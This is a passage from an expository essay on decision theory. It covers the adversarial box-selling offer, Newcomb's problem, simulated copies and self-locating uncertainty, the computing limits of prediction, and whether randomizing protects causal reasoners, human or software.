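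To protect himself, the buyer therefore has to switch unpredictably. Suppose the seller's accuracy would be 0.75 if all her customers deliberated in his usual way, but a share s of them make one extra switch that she can't foresee. Her accuracy is then 0.75 − 0.5s. With $2.10 prizes, a few extra switches would cut her profits, but she would still make money unless s were more than about 45 percent.

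Schwarz accepts that his defense of CDT depends on whether the seller can foresee how the buyer's indecision will end. If the seller can, the buyer has no stable choice and no stable state of indecision. He suggests that declining, which would save the buyer's money, is then intuitively better than buying, but he doesn't derive this advice from CDT. He also says he could understand the view that the norms of rationality give no answer in such a case.

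### Can wavering make the offer impossible?

Neal bases his doubt that anyone could set up the adversarial offer on another puzzle, Newcomb insurance, by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. The opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the participant to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. The transparent box is empty. After choosing but before opening anything, the participant must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The participant believes the predictor's accuracy is above 0.75, the level at which both bets are fair.

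Suppose a causal reasoner plans both steps in advance. He rejects any plan that includes betting on the predictor, because another plan pays $50 more whatever she predicted. This leaves two plans, both of which include betting against her. If he takes one box, he is certain to get $75. If he takes both, he gets $175 if she predicted one box and loses $25 if she predicted two. The more he inclines toward taking both, the more likely he thinks it is that she predicted two, and the better taking one looks. Once he inclines toward one box, taking both looks better again.

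Neal imagines that the participant has a button that switches his provisional choice between one box and two. A bell rings when ten minutes remain, but he can't tell exactly when his time will run out. He keeps pressing the button, spends about half his time on each option, and ends up with whichever is selected at the deadline. A stray thought about dinner or an uncomfortable chair could change when he presses it. Neal concludes that sorting people into categories could not predict such a participant with even 0.8 accuracy, and that only a detailed simulation of his thoughts could. Since Neal expects many participants to reason this way, he thinks Newcomb insurance can't exist by ordinary means. He first assumes that the participant isn't allowed to randomize, but then decides that such a ban would amount to forbidding CDT.

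The adversarial offer has the same instability, and Neal asks whether the same argument would show that it too is impossible. That is harder to show, because Newcomb insurance needs a predictor with an accuracy above 0.75, while the seller can profit from any accuracy above 0.5. If a wavering buyer spends 55 percent of his time on box 1, perhaps because he is a little slower to leave it, a seller who knows this can predict with an accuracy of 0.55 and make about 5 cents a sale with $2.10 prizes. To rule out the offer, Neal would have to show that wavering leaves no such bias. The Zhejiang students had a reason to be unpredictable, and most failed, though a choice that depends on the exact timing of a button press may be harder to predict than a deliberate one.

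The seller also doesn't need to predict everyone. If half her customers waver until their choices are as random as a coin flip, and her accuracy is 0.6 on the rest, her overall accuracy is still 0.55. The orthodox causal reasoner would be among those who don't waver, because he judges the boxes by the beliefs he held before deliberating. Neal's argument therefore gives a determined waverer a plausible defense against a seller who uses statistics, but it doesn't show that she would lack customers.

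### Software that can be reset

Wavering protects software much less. Suppose the seller can make her offer to a program, note what it buys, erase its memory of the sale and start again. She has to run the program, but she doesn't have to read its code or understand how it reasons. If the program is deterministic, it will waver the same way each time and stop at the same point, so one trial is enough to predict what it will buy.

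If its choices vary from trial to trial, perhaps because it stops deliberating when a clock runs out, she can count them. Suppose it buys box 1 in 60 percent of trials. After 101 trials, there is about a 98 percent chance that she has seen it buy box 1 more often than box 2 and so knows which one to leave empty. Because she resets the program, it can't remember earlier offers and change its behavior, whereas the students could do so after each round of rock-paper-scissors.

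It is also harder to argue that a program is an exception. A person knows a great deal about himself that no statistician does, but a copy of a widely used program differs from other copies only in its instructions, its memory and whatever else its owner has given it. Sales to other copies are therefore good evidence about what it will do. The seller can still go wrong if private instructions change its choice, or if it is equally likely to buy either box and she can't foresee which. In the second case, she would learn only that she can't predict better than chance, even after a million trials.

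## Does being simulated change what a causal reasoner should do?

A program that a seller resets between trials can't tell a trial from the real sale. In a trial, its choice determines which box she leaves empty, so an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) and may be in a trial should count that effect too. Several writers have argued that this removes much of the conflict between CDT and its critics.

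### The copy's choice fills the boxes

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes her forecast by running a faithful copy of the agent. The copy goes through the same deliberation, so while the agent deliberates he doesn't know whether he is the copy or the original, even if he knows every rule of the game. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty. If he is the original, leaving the transparent box costs him $1,000. If he is the copy, taking only the opaque box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the original's box.

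Suppose he thinks he is equally likely to be the original or the copy, and he cares how much the original gets. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) calculate in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that taking one box is then better than taking two by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, so CDT recommends taking one. It does so whenever he thinks his probability of being the copy is above 1 in 1,001.

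In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he thought of this argument around 2002, put it on his blog a few years later, and then learned that Neal had independently proposed similar ideas. The philosopher David Lewis had described prediction by replica in 1979, and Neal finds it strange that Lewis and others never asked how the person deciding could know that he wasn't the replica. In 2016, Jessica Taylor wrote on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, about a broader link between CDT, beliefs about which copy one is, and the policy that looks best in advance. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein had proved a result of this kind in 1997 for players who forget their earlier moves.

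Neal now uses the argument to defend CDT. He thinks that a predictor could be right about people 99.99 percent of the time only by simulating their thoughts in detail, in which case CDT recommends taking one box. With a cruder predictor, CDT recommends taking both boxes, which he thinks is also correct. If he is right, the case of a nearly perfect predictor doesn't show that CDT forgoes a million dollars.

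He also shows that the copy and the original shouldn't always do the same thing. Suppose the predictor runs three copies, each making its own random draws, and predicts whatever most of them do. One copy can then take both boxes without changing the prediction if the other two take one. The best policy is to take one box with a probability of about 0.9998, which earns the original an average of eight cents more than always taking one box. This gain would be impossible if all the copies had to choose alike.

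### The same reasoning in the box sale

In the adversarial offer, the best choice depends much more on chance. Suppose the seller runs one copy of the buyer and puts $3 in each box that the copy doesn't buy. The buyer thinks he is equally likely to be the copy or the original, and either way he wants the original to have as much money as possible. Both can choose at random, independently of each other.

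Let a be the probability that each of them buys box 1, and b the probability that each buys box 2. If the buyer is the original, box 1 is full unless the copy bought it, so buying it is worth 3(1 − a) − 1 = 2 − 3a dollars. If he is the copy, buying box 1 causes it to be left empty instead of filled, which costs the original $3 if the original buys it, as happens with probability a.

| Choice | Value if he is the original | Effect on the original if he is the copy | Average |
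|---|---|---|---|
| buy box 1 | 2 − 3a | −3a | 1 − 3a |
| buy box 2 | 2 − 3b | −3b | 1 − 3b |
| decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If he expects to buy either box less than a third of the time, buying that box looks better than declining, so he should buy it more often. Above a third, buying it looks worse. The only stable policy, meaning one he has no reason to depart from while he expects to follow it, is therefore to buy each box with probability 1/3 and decline with probability 1/3.

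This is also the best policy judged in advance. Each box adds a(2 − 3a) to his expected gain. That amount is largest at a = 1/3, where it equals $1/3, so the two boxes give him $2/3 per offer. The seller makes a sale on two thirds of her offers, but the copy bought the same box in only a third of those sales, so her accuracy is 1/3 and she loses an average of $1 per sale.

A buyer who is sure he is the original would never decline. He would buy each box half the time, which Oesterheld and Conitzer identify as the only stable policy for an ordinary causal reasoner with private coins, and he would gain 50 cents. He would earn about 17 cents more if he allowed for the possibility that he is the copy.

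All of this depends on the copy's draws being independent of the original's. If the copy reproduces the original's draws, which a seller could arrange if she had the seed a program uses to compute them, any box the original buys is empty. The same policy then loses $1 on two-thirds of offers, an average of $2/3 per offer. If she reproduces the draws only half the time, the policy breaks even.

As with other forecasts, the seller loses less if she leaves one box empty at random when the copy declines. Cooper and colleagues use this version of the offer and find that the only stable policy is to buy each box half the time. The buyer then gains 50 cents per offer, the same as if the seller had guessed.

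Cooper and colleagues prove more generally that if the draws are independent and the forecast changes smoothly with the agent's probabilities, the policy that is best in advance is always stable for a causal reasoner with the right beliefs about which copy he is. Those beliefs are harder to work out when the seller only sometimes runs a copy. Suppose she flips a coin. On heads she leaves a randomly chosen box empty, and on tails she runs one copy and fills the boxes as in the example. The buyer could be the original after heads, the original after tails, or the copy after tails.

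Philosophers disagree about the probabilities here, as they do in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which a coin flip decides whether someone is woken once or twice. "Thirders" give each of the three situations a probability of 1/3, because over many offers each would occur equally often. "Halfers" keep the probability of heads at 1/2, which leaves 1/4 for being the copy. A thirder would buy each box with probability 5/12 and gain about 52 cents per offer, while a halfer would buy each with probability 1/2 and gain 50 cents. Cooper and colleagues build on thirding because only the thirder's policy is the best in advance, though in this case it gains only about two cents more per offer.

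### Does the copy have to be conscious?

Neal assumes that consciousness depends on what a process does, not what it is made of, so that a detailed simulation of a person would be conscious and couldn't tell whether it was the simulation or the original. Someone might instead believe that the simulation would behave the same way but experience nothing. Neal accepts that this person could conclude from having experiences that he is the original, and should then take both boxes.

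If a person concludes that they are the original and takes both boxes, an accurate copy would reach the same conclusion by the same steps and take both boxes too. The person's belief would be true, but the opaque box would be empty. A program is in an even weaker position, because any calculation that leads it to conclude that it is the original will also run in the copy, where the conclusion is false. The program can take this into account without a view about consciousness. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that is certain to act as the agent does, whatever is going on inside it.

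For people, the harder question is whether anyone could make the copy. Neal notes that quantum physics rules out a perfect one, and he expects that even a very good simulation of some people would sometimes choose differently from them. Aaronson thinks such puzzles can be avoided only if minds can't be copied, but he warns that this is no evidence that they can't be. Neal accepts that a predictor could copy an AI perfectly, but he leaves open whether an AI in that position should choose as a human should.

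### Does the copy care about the original's money?

The seller will probably delete the copy once it has chosen, so the copy gains nothing for itself from a full box. A buyer who wouldn't care about the original's money if he were the copy should decide as if he were certainly the original. CDT then recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem again. Neal doubts that such indifference makes sense, because the copy is never sure that it isn't the original and their thoughts are nearly identical. Someone who cared only about his exact present self would also have no reason to care about himself tomorrow.

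Concern for the original changes what the buyer of boxes does only if, as the copy, he values a dollar for the original at more than a third of a dollar. He will then sometimes decline. If he values it at a third of a dollar or less, he will still never decline and will buy each box half the time.

For software, the answer depends on how its goal is specified. If a purchasing program is meant to maximize the balance of a particular customer's bank account, a copy of it has the same goal, and the copy's choice in the trial affects that account. If the program is meant to maximize whatever balance it is shown, the copy will try to increase a made-up number in the seller's test environment, and it has no reason to decline under this argument.

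### Can the buyer tell a trial from the sale?

If the buyer could always recognize a trial, he could do much better than $2/3. The copy would decline, the seller would fill both boxes, and the original would pay $1 for a box containing $3. The seller therefore has a strong reason to make her trials look exactly like the sale.

Suppose she succeeds, but the buyer misjudges the probability q that he is the copy. If he puts q at 1/4 or more, his stable policy is to buy each box with probability 2(1 − q)/3. If he puts it lower, he always buys, choosing each box half the time. A buyer who is 90 percent sure that he is the copy would buy each box only one time in fifteen, and would gain 24 cents per offer instead of the 67 he would gain without the mistake. A buyer who thinks the chance is only 10 percent would gain 50 cents. Such mistakes reduce his gain, but they don't cause a loss as long as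 the draws are independent.

Neal also mentions, but sets aside, the possibility that the whole scenario is unreal, with no original and no money. None of the buyer's choices would matter then, so this possibility reduces the value of every option in the same proportion and doesn't change which is best.

A seller could also run copies without telling him. If he thinks the chance of this is less than one in three, a thirder's calculation puts his chance of being a copy below one in four, and he will never decline. His reasoning about simulation would be sound but would not change what he did. He would be partly an uninformed victim, because part of his mistake would be about how she makes her forecasts.

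### Sellers who don't run a copy

A seller who predicts from statistics creates no simulated copy that the buyer might be. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where the predictor might use church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. These records don't simulate a resident's reasoning, so he can't suspect that he is a copy the predictor is running. The simulation argument therefore doesn't change an orthodox causal reasoner's calculation, and in the adversarial offer he keeps buying and losing money.

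The argument doesn't fully apply even if her records come from earlier sales to copies of the same program. An early buyer affects which box a later buyer finds empty, but he knows he is making a real purchase. If he wants money only for his own owner, he has no reason to consider the later buyers.

It is harder to say whether inspecting a program's code counts as simulating it. A seller who reads in the code that the program always picks the first of two equally good options can forecast its choice without running it. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with a forecast even when the forecast isn't literally a simulation, and they work out how he could assign probabilities to being one. They treat him as more likely to be a forecast the more strongly that forecast responds to his policy.

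It is hard to say which predictions of himself the buyer should identify with. A statistical forecast also tends to match what he does, and if he identifies with that too, he will act on correlations that CDT tells him to ignore. Cooper and colleagues measure success by the policy an evidential reasoner would choose in advance, and they acknowledge that a causal reasoner may rank policies differently. If the predictor relies on genes, for example, someone already alive can't change the forecast by committing to one box, so ordinary CDT tells him to take two. A causal reasoner who identifies with every accurate forecast of himself would avoid the seller's trap, but he would lose most of what separates him from an evidential reasoner.

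An inspector may also be able to read the exact probabilities in a program's code and react sharply to small differences, for example by treating a program that always declines differently from one that declines 99.9 percent of the time. Cooper and colleagues prove that when a small change in probability can make the forecast jump, in some problems no reasonable set of beliefs about being a copy makes the best policy stable for a causal reasoner.

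### Sellers who run several copies, or an exact one

Running more copies of the buyer can help the seller even if the copies randomize independently. Cooper and colleagues describe a seller who runs four copies. If all four buy the same box, she puts $3 in the other. If all four decline, she puts $3 in one box at random, and if they disagree, she leaves both empty. The best policy the buyer could choose in advance is to decline about 95 percent of the time, which earns about one cent per offer, and by their theorem this policy is stable.

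It isn't the only stable policy, however. Suppose the buyer expects to buy every time, choosing box 1 with probability 0.79 and box 2 with probability 0.21. He thinks he is four times as likely to be a copy as the original. If he is a copy, buying box 1 may make all four copies' choices match, which would put $3 in box 2, and the original might then buy box 2. Averaged over all five possibilities, buying either box looks about 5 cents better than declining, so he has no reason to change his policy. But the four copies usually disagree, and when they agree, the original usually buys the same box they did, so he loses an average of 75 cents per offer. The policy that is best in advance would avoid this loss, but both policies pass his stability test.

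The seller does best if she can reproduce the buyer's choice exactly, either because he is a deterministic program or because she can repeat his random draws. Declining every time is then his best policy in advance, but Cooper and colleagues show that a causal reasoner won't choose it, even if he fully accounts for the chance that he is the copy. In their version, the seller leaves one box empty at random if the copy declines. Suppose the buyer thinks his other self is at least as likely to buy box 1 as box 2. If he is the original, box 2 has at least an even chance of holding $3, so it looks worth buying. If he is the copy, buying box 2 puts the money in box 1, which the original is at least as likely to choose, so this is no worse than declining. He therefore buys box 2. His other self does the same, so the original finds box 2 empty and loses his dollar.

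If the seller instead fills both boxes whenever the copy declines, the buyer will sometimes refuse. By the calculation in the table, a buyer who thinks his other self has a 40 percent chance of buying each box expects buying either one to leave him 20 cents worse off than declining, so he declines. If the buyer is deterministic, his copy also declines, and he loses nothing. Leaving one box empty at random therefore also protects the seller against a buyer who suspects he is a copy.

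The possibility of being simulated therefore protects a causal reasoner against a seller who runs one copy of him with independent random draws, as long as he knows that she does this and he cares about the original's money. It doesn't protect him against a seller who predicts his choice from statistics, and he can't rely on it against one who reproduces his choice exactly. In the last case, he correctly believes that the copy's choice determines what the boxes contain, but he still evaluates each purchase as if the other instance of him might choose differently.

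## How much computing power does the predictor need, and can the agent out-model it?

A seller can predict exactly how a deterministic program will respond to her offer by running a copy of the program on it. She needs the program's code, any other input it will receive, and enough computing power to run it once. Because she writes the offer herself, she can do this as early as she likes.

Oesterheld and Conitzer use this case against causal decision theorists who say that nobody could predict a true follower of CDT. Anyone with the code can predict a deterministic program, so these theorists would have to say that no such program can follow CDT, a conclusion Oesterheld and Conitzer find unsatisfactory. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) describes a repeated version of the trap, in which the predictor runs her model of the agent before each round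 and an agent that follows CDT loses every time.

### What a copy costs

Running a copy of the agent takes about as much computing as the agent uses to make its decision. If the agent uses 5 cents of computing to decide about a $1 box, the seller's forecast also costs about 5 cents, and she keeps about 95 cents. The agent could make the forecast unprofitable by spending more than $1 on each decision, but its computing bill would then exceed the most it could lose to her.

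Even that works only if she has to run a new copy for every sale. If 1,000 customers use the same deterministic program with the same instructions, she can predict what all of them will do from one run. A $1 run then adds a tenth of a cent to the cost of each sale.

### Why no shortcut works for every program

No method can work out every program's choice without running it, so a seller can't always save money that way. The physicist Seth Lloyd (2013) argues this in *A Turing test for free will* by adapting Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

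Suppose a method could correctly predict whether any program will answer yes, answer no, or never answer. Anyone could then write a program that applies the method to its own code and does something other than what the method predicts. If the method predicts yes, for example, the program answers no, so the prediction is wrong.

Real decisions have deadlines, and a deadline makes prediction possible because a predictor can run a program that must answer within some time T until the time is up. But as *Free agency and determinism* (2021) recounts, Lloyd uses a theorem by Hartmanis and Stearns to show that any method that works for all such programs must sometimes take longer than T. If it always finished with time to spare, a program could apply it to itself and give the opposite answer before its deadline. A seller who wants one method that is always right can therefore do little better than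 run the program.

She doesn't usually need such a method, because she is dealing with one program at a time, and studying its code for a minute may show her what it will decide after an hour of deliberation. She can also profit when some of her predictions are wrong. Suppose a full run costs 90 cents on a $1 box, and a one-cent shortcut is right 60 percent of the time. She earns 10 cents a sale with the full run and up to 19 cents with the shortcut. Lloyd's result doesn't establish which programs have good shortcuts, so researchers have to measure this for each kind of program, such as language models.

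### The agent that predicts its predictor

The agent could also try to predict the seller. In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven argues that an agent who does this well enough is impossible to predict. He considers someone who cares more about proving a prediction wrong than about any other difference between his options. This person has all the predictor's data about him and can work out everything that follows from it before he has to choose.

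Suppose the data implies that a person will choose option A. The person can work this out too, so he chooses something else, and the prediction is false. Scriven concludes that the data implies either a false prediction or none. He adds that programming a computer to behave this way would be simple.

A buyer of boxes has good reason to do the same. If he can repeat the seller's calculation, he knows which box she left empty and buys the other, for a gain of $2. If he chose by a coin flip she couldn't foresee, he would gain 50 cents on average. The $1.50 difference matches Scriven's formula for this advantage, which is the value of a surprise ($3) divided by the number of options (two).

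Reversing her prediction doesn't help the predictor, because the buyer copies whatever she finally concludes and can repeat every reversal. A third person watching both could predict that he will buy the box she filled. Scriven agrees, unless the buyer also wants to prove the third person wrong and knows what that person knows.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson reply that Scriven assumes, without saying so, that the predictor and the person avoiding prediction both have enough time to finish their calculations. If the predictor ran out of time, her failure would show only that she needed a better computer. But how much calculation each needs depends on how much the other does.

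For example, suppose the predictor needs as long to predict the agent as the agent spends deciding, and the agent needs slightly longer than the predictor spent to repeat the predictor's calculation and then choose. If the agent has ten minutes and the predictor has an hour, the predictor can follow the agent's reasoning to the end, and the agent runs out of time before learning the prediction. If their times are swapped, the predictor has to guess, and the agent may be able to reproduce the guess and do the opposite. They can't both finish, whatever times they have, because the predictor would need at least as long as the agent has, and the agent would need longer than the predictor has.

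Lewis and Richardson accept that for any given predictor there could be someone with enough computing power to escape her, and that for any given person there could be a predictor with enough computing power to predict him. It doesn't follow that there could be one person whom no possible predictor could predict, which is what Scriven needs. If that person is allowed unlimited time, the predictor can have unlimited time too, and then neither ever finishes.

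### Two programs that simulate each other

Suppose the seller's program runs the buyer's program and puts nothing in whichever box that program buys. The buyer's program runs the seller's program and buys whichever box that program fills. Starting the seller's program then starts a copy of the buyer's, which starts a copy of the seller's, and so on. Each copy waits for the one inside it, so none returns an answer, however fast the computer is.

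A time limit stops the two programs from simulating each other forever. Suppose the buyer's program gives up after ten seconds of computing and buys box 1, while the seller's program can run for a minute. The seller's program can then simulate the buyer until the copy gives up and buys box 1, so it leaves box 1 empty. If instead the seller's program gives up after ten seconds and leaves box 1 empty, while the buyer's can run for a minute, the buyer's simulation shows that box 1 is empty, and the buyer gains $2 by buying box 2.

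A copy of a program usually runs more slowly than the original, so a small advantage in computing time may not be enough to predict it. Suppose a copy takes twice as long, and one program can run for ten seconds before giving up while the other can run for 15. Neither can simulate the other to the end, so both fall back on their default choices, and the winner is whoever chose a default last, after reading the other's code.

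The seller could reason about the buyer's code instead of running it, but this doesn't help her if the buyer has much more computing power. He can run whatever program she used to make her prediction, then buy the box she didn't predict.

The order of events gives each side an advantage. The seller has to finish her forecast before she fills the boxes, while the buyer can go on calculating until he chooses. If he has no deadline, he can spend a week repeating a forecast that took her a day. But she sets the terms of the offer. If it expires in ten seconds, she can spend the previous day running copies of him for ten seconds each, and he would need a far faster computer to repeat that day's work in time. An agent that always answers at once gives her this advantage even if she sets no deadline.

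### When the stronger computer gains nothing

In the box sale, the buyer gains from knowing what the seller predicted, but in Newcomb's problem that knowledge can cost an agent almost a million dollars. Contributors to decision theory forums call this difficulty "agent simulates predictor". *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a post on the Alignment Forum, presents a version by Gary Drescher. The predictor can't simulate the agent in detail, but she knows which decision theory it follows and how much computing power it has. The agent can simulate her completely.

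The agent follows updateless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory, and would normally take only the opaque box. Here it first simulates the predictor and learns whether the box is full. Its choice then no longer seems to affect the contents, so it takes both boxes for the extra $1,000. The predictor knows that an agent with this theory and this much computing power will reason this way, so she leaves the opaque box empty. The agent simulates her accurately but gets only $1,000. An agent that couldn't simulate her might have taken one box and received $1,000,000.

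The post also gives a formal model, credited to Vladimir Slepnev. The agent looks for a proof that one of its actions leads to the highest payoff, then to the next highest, and so on, and takes the first action it finds such a proof for. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do. One of them uses the standard axioms of arithmetic, and the other uses the stronger axioms of set theory, which can prove that whatever arithmetic proves is true. The one using set theory can only search proofs up to a certain length.

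When the agent has the stronger axioms, it can prove that the predictor's forecast will match its action. It therefore proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000, takes one box, and finds it full. When the agent has the greater computing power, it can trace every step of the predictor's search. If the box is full, it proves that taking both yields $1,001,000, and if the box is empty, it proves that taking both yields $1,000. It takes both in either case, and the predictor proves this in advance and leaves the box empty. A commenter suggested that taking both boxes might be right here, because the agent can calculate the predictor's forecasts but can't prove from its own axioms that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so it has no proof that the forecasts are reliable.

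*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a game, also by Slepnev, in which a human beats an agent that can simulate her. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each receives that many dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The human expects the agent to foresee whatever she writes, so she writes 9. The agent does foresee it, and the best it can do is write 1.

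Their blackmail example shows that choosing last can also be a weakness. A researcher who can predict an agent perfectly from its source code has a virus that will crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million, unless the agent pays him $100 million within a day. He releases the virus only if he is quite sure that the agent will pay, so an agent that would refuse never faces the threat. An agent that follows CDT pays once the virus is out, since $100 million is less than $150 million. More computing power wouldn't help it, because it already knows everything relevant.

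These agents would do better if the other party correctly expected them to take one box, insist on a bigger share, or refuse to pay. The buyer of boxes, however, does better if the seller is wrong about him. Out-computing a predictor therefore helps agents like the buyer, but it can hurt agents that gain from being predictable. The forum post concludes that the agent in Drescher's version would be better off with a decision theory that takes one box, as long as the predictor can work out that it will.

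### How much larger must the stronger machine be?

Lewis and Richardson show that one side must run out of time, but not how big an advantage the other needs. Game theorists have studied a version of this question using finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states. The current state determines the machine's move, and the opponent's move determines the next state.

The machines play matching pennies repeatedly. In each round, both choose heads or tails, and the predictor wins $1 if the choices match and loses $1 if they don't. With accuracy α, she gains 2α − 1 dollars per round on average, which is also the most a seller with two $1 boxes can earn per sale. She knows how many states the agent has but hasn't read its code, so she must learn from its play.

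An agent with n states can protect itself by privately choosing a random sequence of n heads and tails and repeating it forever. Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, proved that the predictor's advantage then shrinks to zero as n grows, even if the predictor has a number of states polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. Neyman's survey, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, gives a stronger result, that the advantage vanishes as long as the logarithm of the predictor's number of states becomes negligible compared with n. This result is about the limit, so it doesn't rule out a useful advantage for a 1,000-state predictor over a ten-state agent.

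Neyman shows that if the predictor's machine has more than bⁿ states, for some fixed b greater than 2, her accuracy approaches 100 percent as n grows. In *Complexity and Effective Prediction*, Neyman and Spencer (2008) found no abrupt change at exactly 2ⁿ, since she still wins nearly every round with about 1.999ⁿ states.

Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, proved that a single machine can beat every n-state machine in all but finitely many rounds if its number of states is 2ⁿ times a polynomial in n. No machine with far fewer than 2ⁿ states can do so. Ben-Porath's method tests one possible opponent after another and moves on whenever it loses a round. With ten states, there are about 10²⁴ possible opponents. Makarov's machine considers only how an opponent moves while losing, which leaves fewer than 41,000 patterns. A seller might hope to find a similar shortcut,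 because she needs to predict only the part of the agent's behavior that affects her bet.

Reading the code helps even more. If the predictor knows everything about an n-state machine except which state it starts in, she needs at most n² states to beat it. For a 20-state agent, she needs at most 400 states, compared with roughly a million if she knows only its size.

The exponential gap in states protects the agent less than it seems to, because the number of states a computer can be in doubles with every bit of memory. Suppose an agent repeats a fixed sequence of 1,000 private coin flips. The predictor needs about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states to beat it, but a computer with little more than 125 bytes of memory has that many. If she knows the sequence's length, she can record the first 1,000 rounds and win every round after that.

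In *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, Fortnow and Whang consider a predictor that remembers every round. They prove that a fairly fast program can beat any finite automaton at matching pennies after a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the automaton's size. The program learns from each loss and stops investigating once it finds a cycle of moves that always wins. They also prove that some program can eventually beat every opponent that runs in polynomial time, though it may need far more computing power than its opponents. Neither result holds in general for opponents that make random choices.

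A one-time sale gives the seller no earlier rounds to learn from, but she can get the same information by resetting copies of the agent. A buyer who isn't an orthodox causal reasoner could also respond to a loss by never buying again, whereas an agent playing matching pennies can't punish the predictor for experimenting.

The agent can be safe without any secrets if its machine is much larger than the predictor's. Neyman shows that if the predictor has m states and the agent's number of states grows faster than m log m, the agent can play a fixed sequence of moves that keeps the predictor's average winnings close to zero. This holds even if she knows the sequence and chooses the best m-state machine to play against it, because there are too few m-state machines to match every sequence that long. If m is 1,000, m log m is about 10,000 (in base 2), so the agent would need many times 10,000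 states.

### What the agent needs in order to escape

An agent needs more computing power than the seller, the chance to move after her, or information she doesn't have, unless it declines the adversarial offer.

More computing power helps only if the agent knows what to compute. To repeat the seller's forecast, it needs her program and her data, which she can keep private even if the agent's own code is public. Scriven accepts that a predictor whose data or skills are a mystery will succeed for as long as they remain one. He also warns against overestimating her. Suppose an agent assumes that she ran a copy of it, works out that the copy would have bought box 1, and buys box 2. If she actually forecast box 2 because sales records showed that most customers buy it, the agent's box is empty. Scriven expects such errors to come to light when the predictor acts on her forecasts, and he advises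 a predictor with secret data to save it for a very large gain. One expensive sale would therefore suit her better than many cheap ones.

Moving later helps an agent that can repeat the predictor's forecast but needs more time to do it. The agent would have to refuse offers with short deadlines, or at least take as long over them as the predictor took to prepare them. Waiting doesn't help if the agent can't find out how the predictor made the forecast.

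An agent with a slow computer and public code can protect itself by basing its choice on information the seller lacks. For example, its program could buy box 1 if the last digit of tomorrow's closing stock index is even, and box 2 if it is odd. If the seller has to fill the boxes today, she can't work out which box the agent will buy, however much computing power she has.

Private information that the agent already has can run out, as the 1,000 coin flips did. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) shows that if there are no one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, an efficient program that plays matching pennies with fewer random bits than rounds will lose money on average to some efficient opponent. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, though nobody has proved it. If they do, a short secret can protect an agent through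 a much longer series of sales, as long as the seller doesn't learn it.

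## Does randomizing protect the agent?

An agent can always create new private information by flipping a coin. Suppose the buyer in the adversarial offer flips a fair coin after the seller has filled the boxes, then buys box 1 on heads and box 2 on tails. If she left one box empty, he finds $3 half the time and gains 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 on average. If she filled both, he gains $2. So under the original offer's rules, his average gain is at least $0.50, however much she knows about him and however fast her computer is.

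The seller can cut the buyer's gain to 5 cents by offering $2.10 prizes, but a causal reasoner isn't certain to buy if the prizes are $2 or less.

The coin protects him best when it is fair. Let p be the probability that it sends him to box 1. A seller who knows p puts no money in the box he is more likely to buy, so her accuracy is the larger of p and 1 − p. If p is 0.6, she leaves box 1 empty and is right 60 percent of the time. With $3 prizes, he still gains an average of 0.4 × $3 − $1 = $0.20, but with $2.10 prizes, he loses an average of $0.16.

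| Probability of buying box 1 | Seller's accuracy | Buyer's average with $3 prizes | Buyer's average with $2.10 prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +$0.50 | +$0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | +$0.20 | −$0.16 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | −$0.25 | −$0.48 |
| 1 | 1 | −$1.00 | −$1.00 |

A bias in the coin mainly hurts a buyer who doesn't know about it. A causal reasoner who knew that his coin favored box 1, and that the seller knew this too, would conclude that box 2 was full and buy it without flipping the coin.

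A buyer can also get fair flips from a biased coin using the mathematician John von Neumann's method. He tosses the coin twice, buys box 1 if it lands heads then tails, buys box 2 if it lands tails then heads, and starts again if both tosses match. With a 0.6 coin, each box has a 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 chance of being chosen on each pair of tosses, so he needs about four tosses on average. The method works even if he doesn't know the bias, as long as the bias stays the same and one toss doesn't affect the next.

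### Why a causal reasoner may not use the coin

An orthodox causal reasoner has no positive reason to choose between the boxes by flipping a fair coin. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that he will consider flipping only when he is indifferent between them. By his own beliefs, a flip is worth the average of the two boxes' values, which can't be more than the larger value. The buyer who was 80 percent sure that the seller had predicted box 1 expects to gain $0.50 by flipping but $1.40 from box 2, so he buys box 2.

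An evidential reasoner ranks the options differently. If the seller's accuracy is 0.75, he expects to lose 25 cents by choosing either box himself and to gain nothing by declining. The coin's result gives him no evidence about her prediction, so he expects to gain 50 cents by flipping. He therefore flips, whereas without a coin he would decline the offer.

If the causal reasoner thinks the boxes are equally likely to be full, flipping a coin is just as good as buying either one. CDT then allows him to flip, but it also allows a fixed rule for breaking the tie, such as taking the box that comes first alphabetically. A seller who knows the rule leaves that box empty every time.

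She can also remove the tie by always putting an extra cent in box 1, whatever she predicted. If the buyer is sure that she expected him to buy something, the boxes look equally good to him only if he thinks the probability that she predicted box 1 is 301/600, or about 0.5017. With any other belief, he prefers one box and buys it without randomizing.

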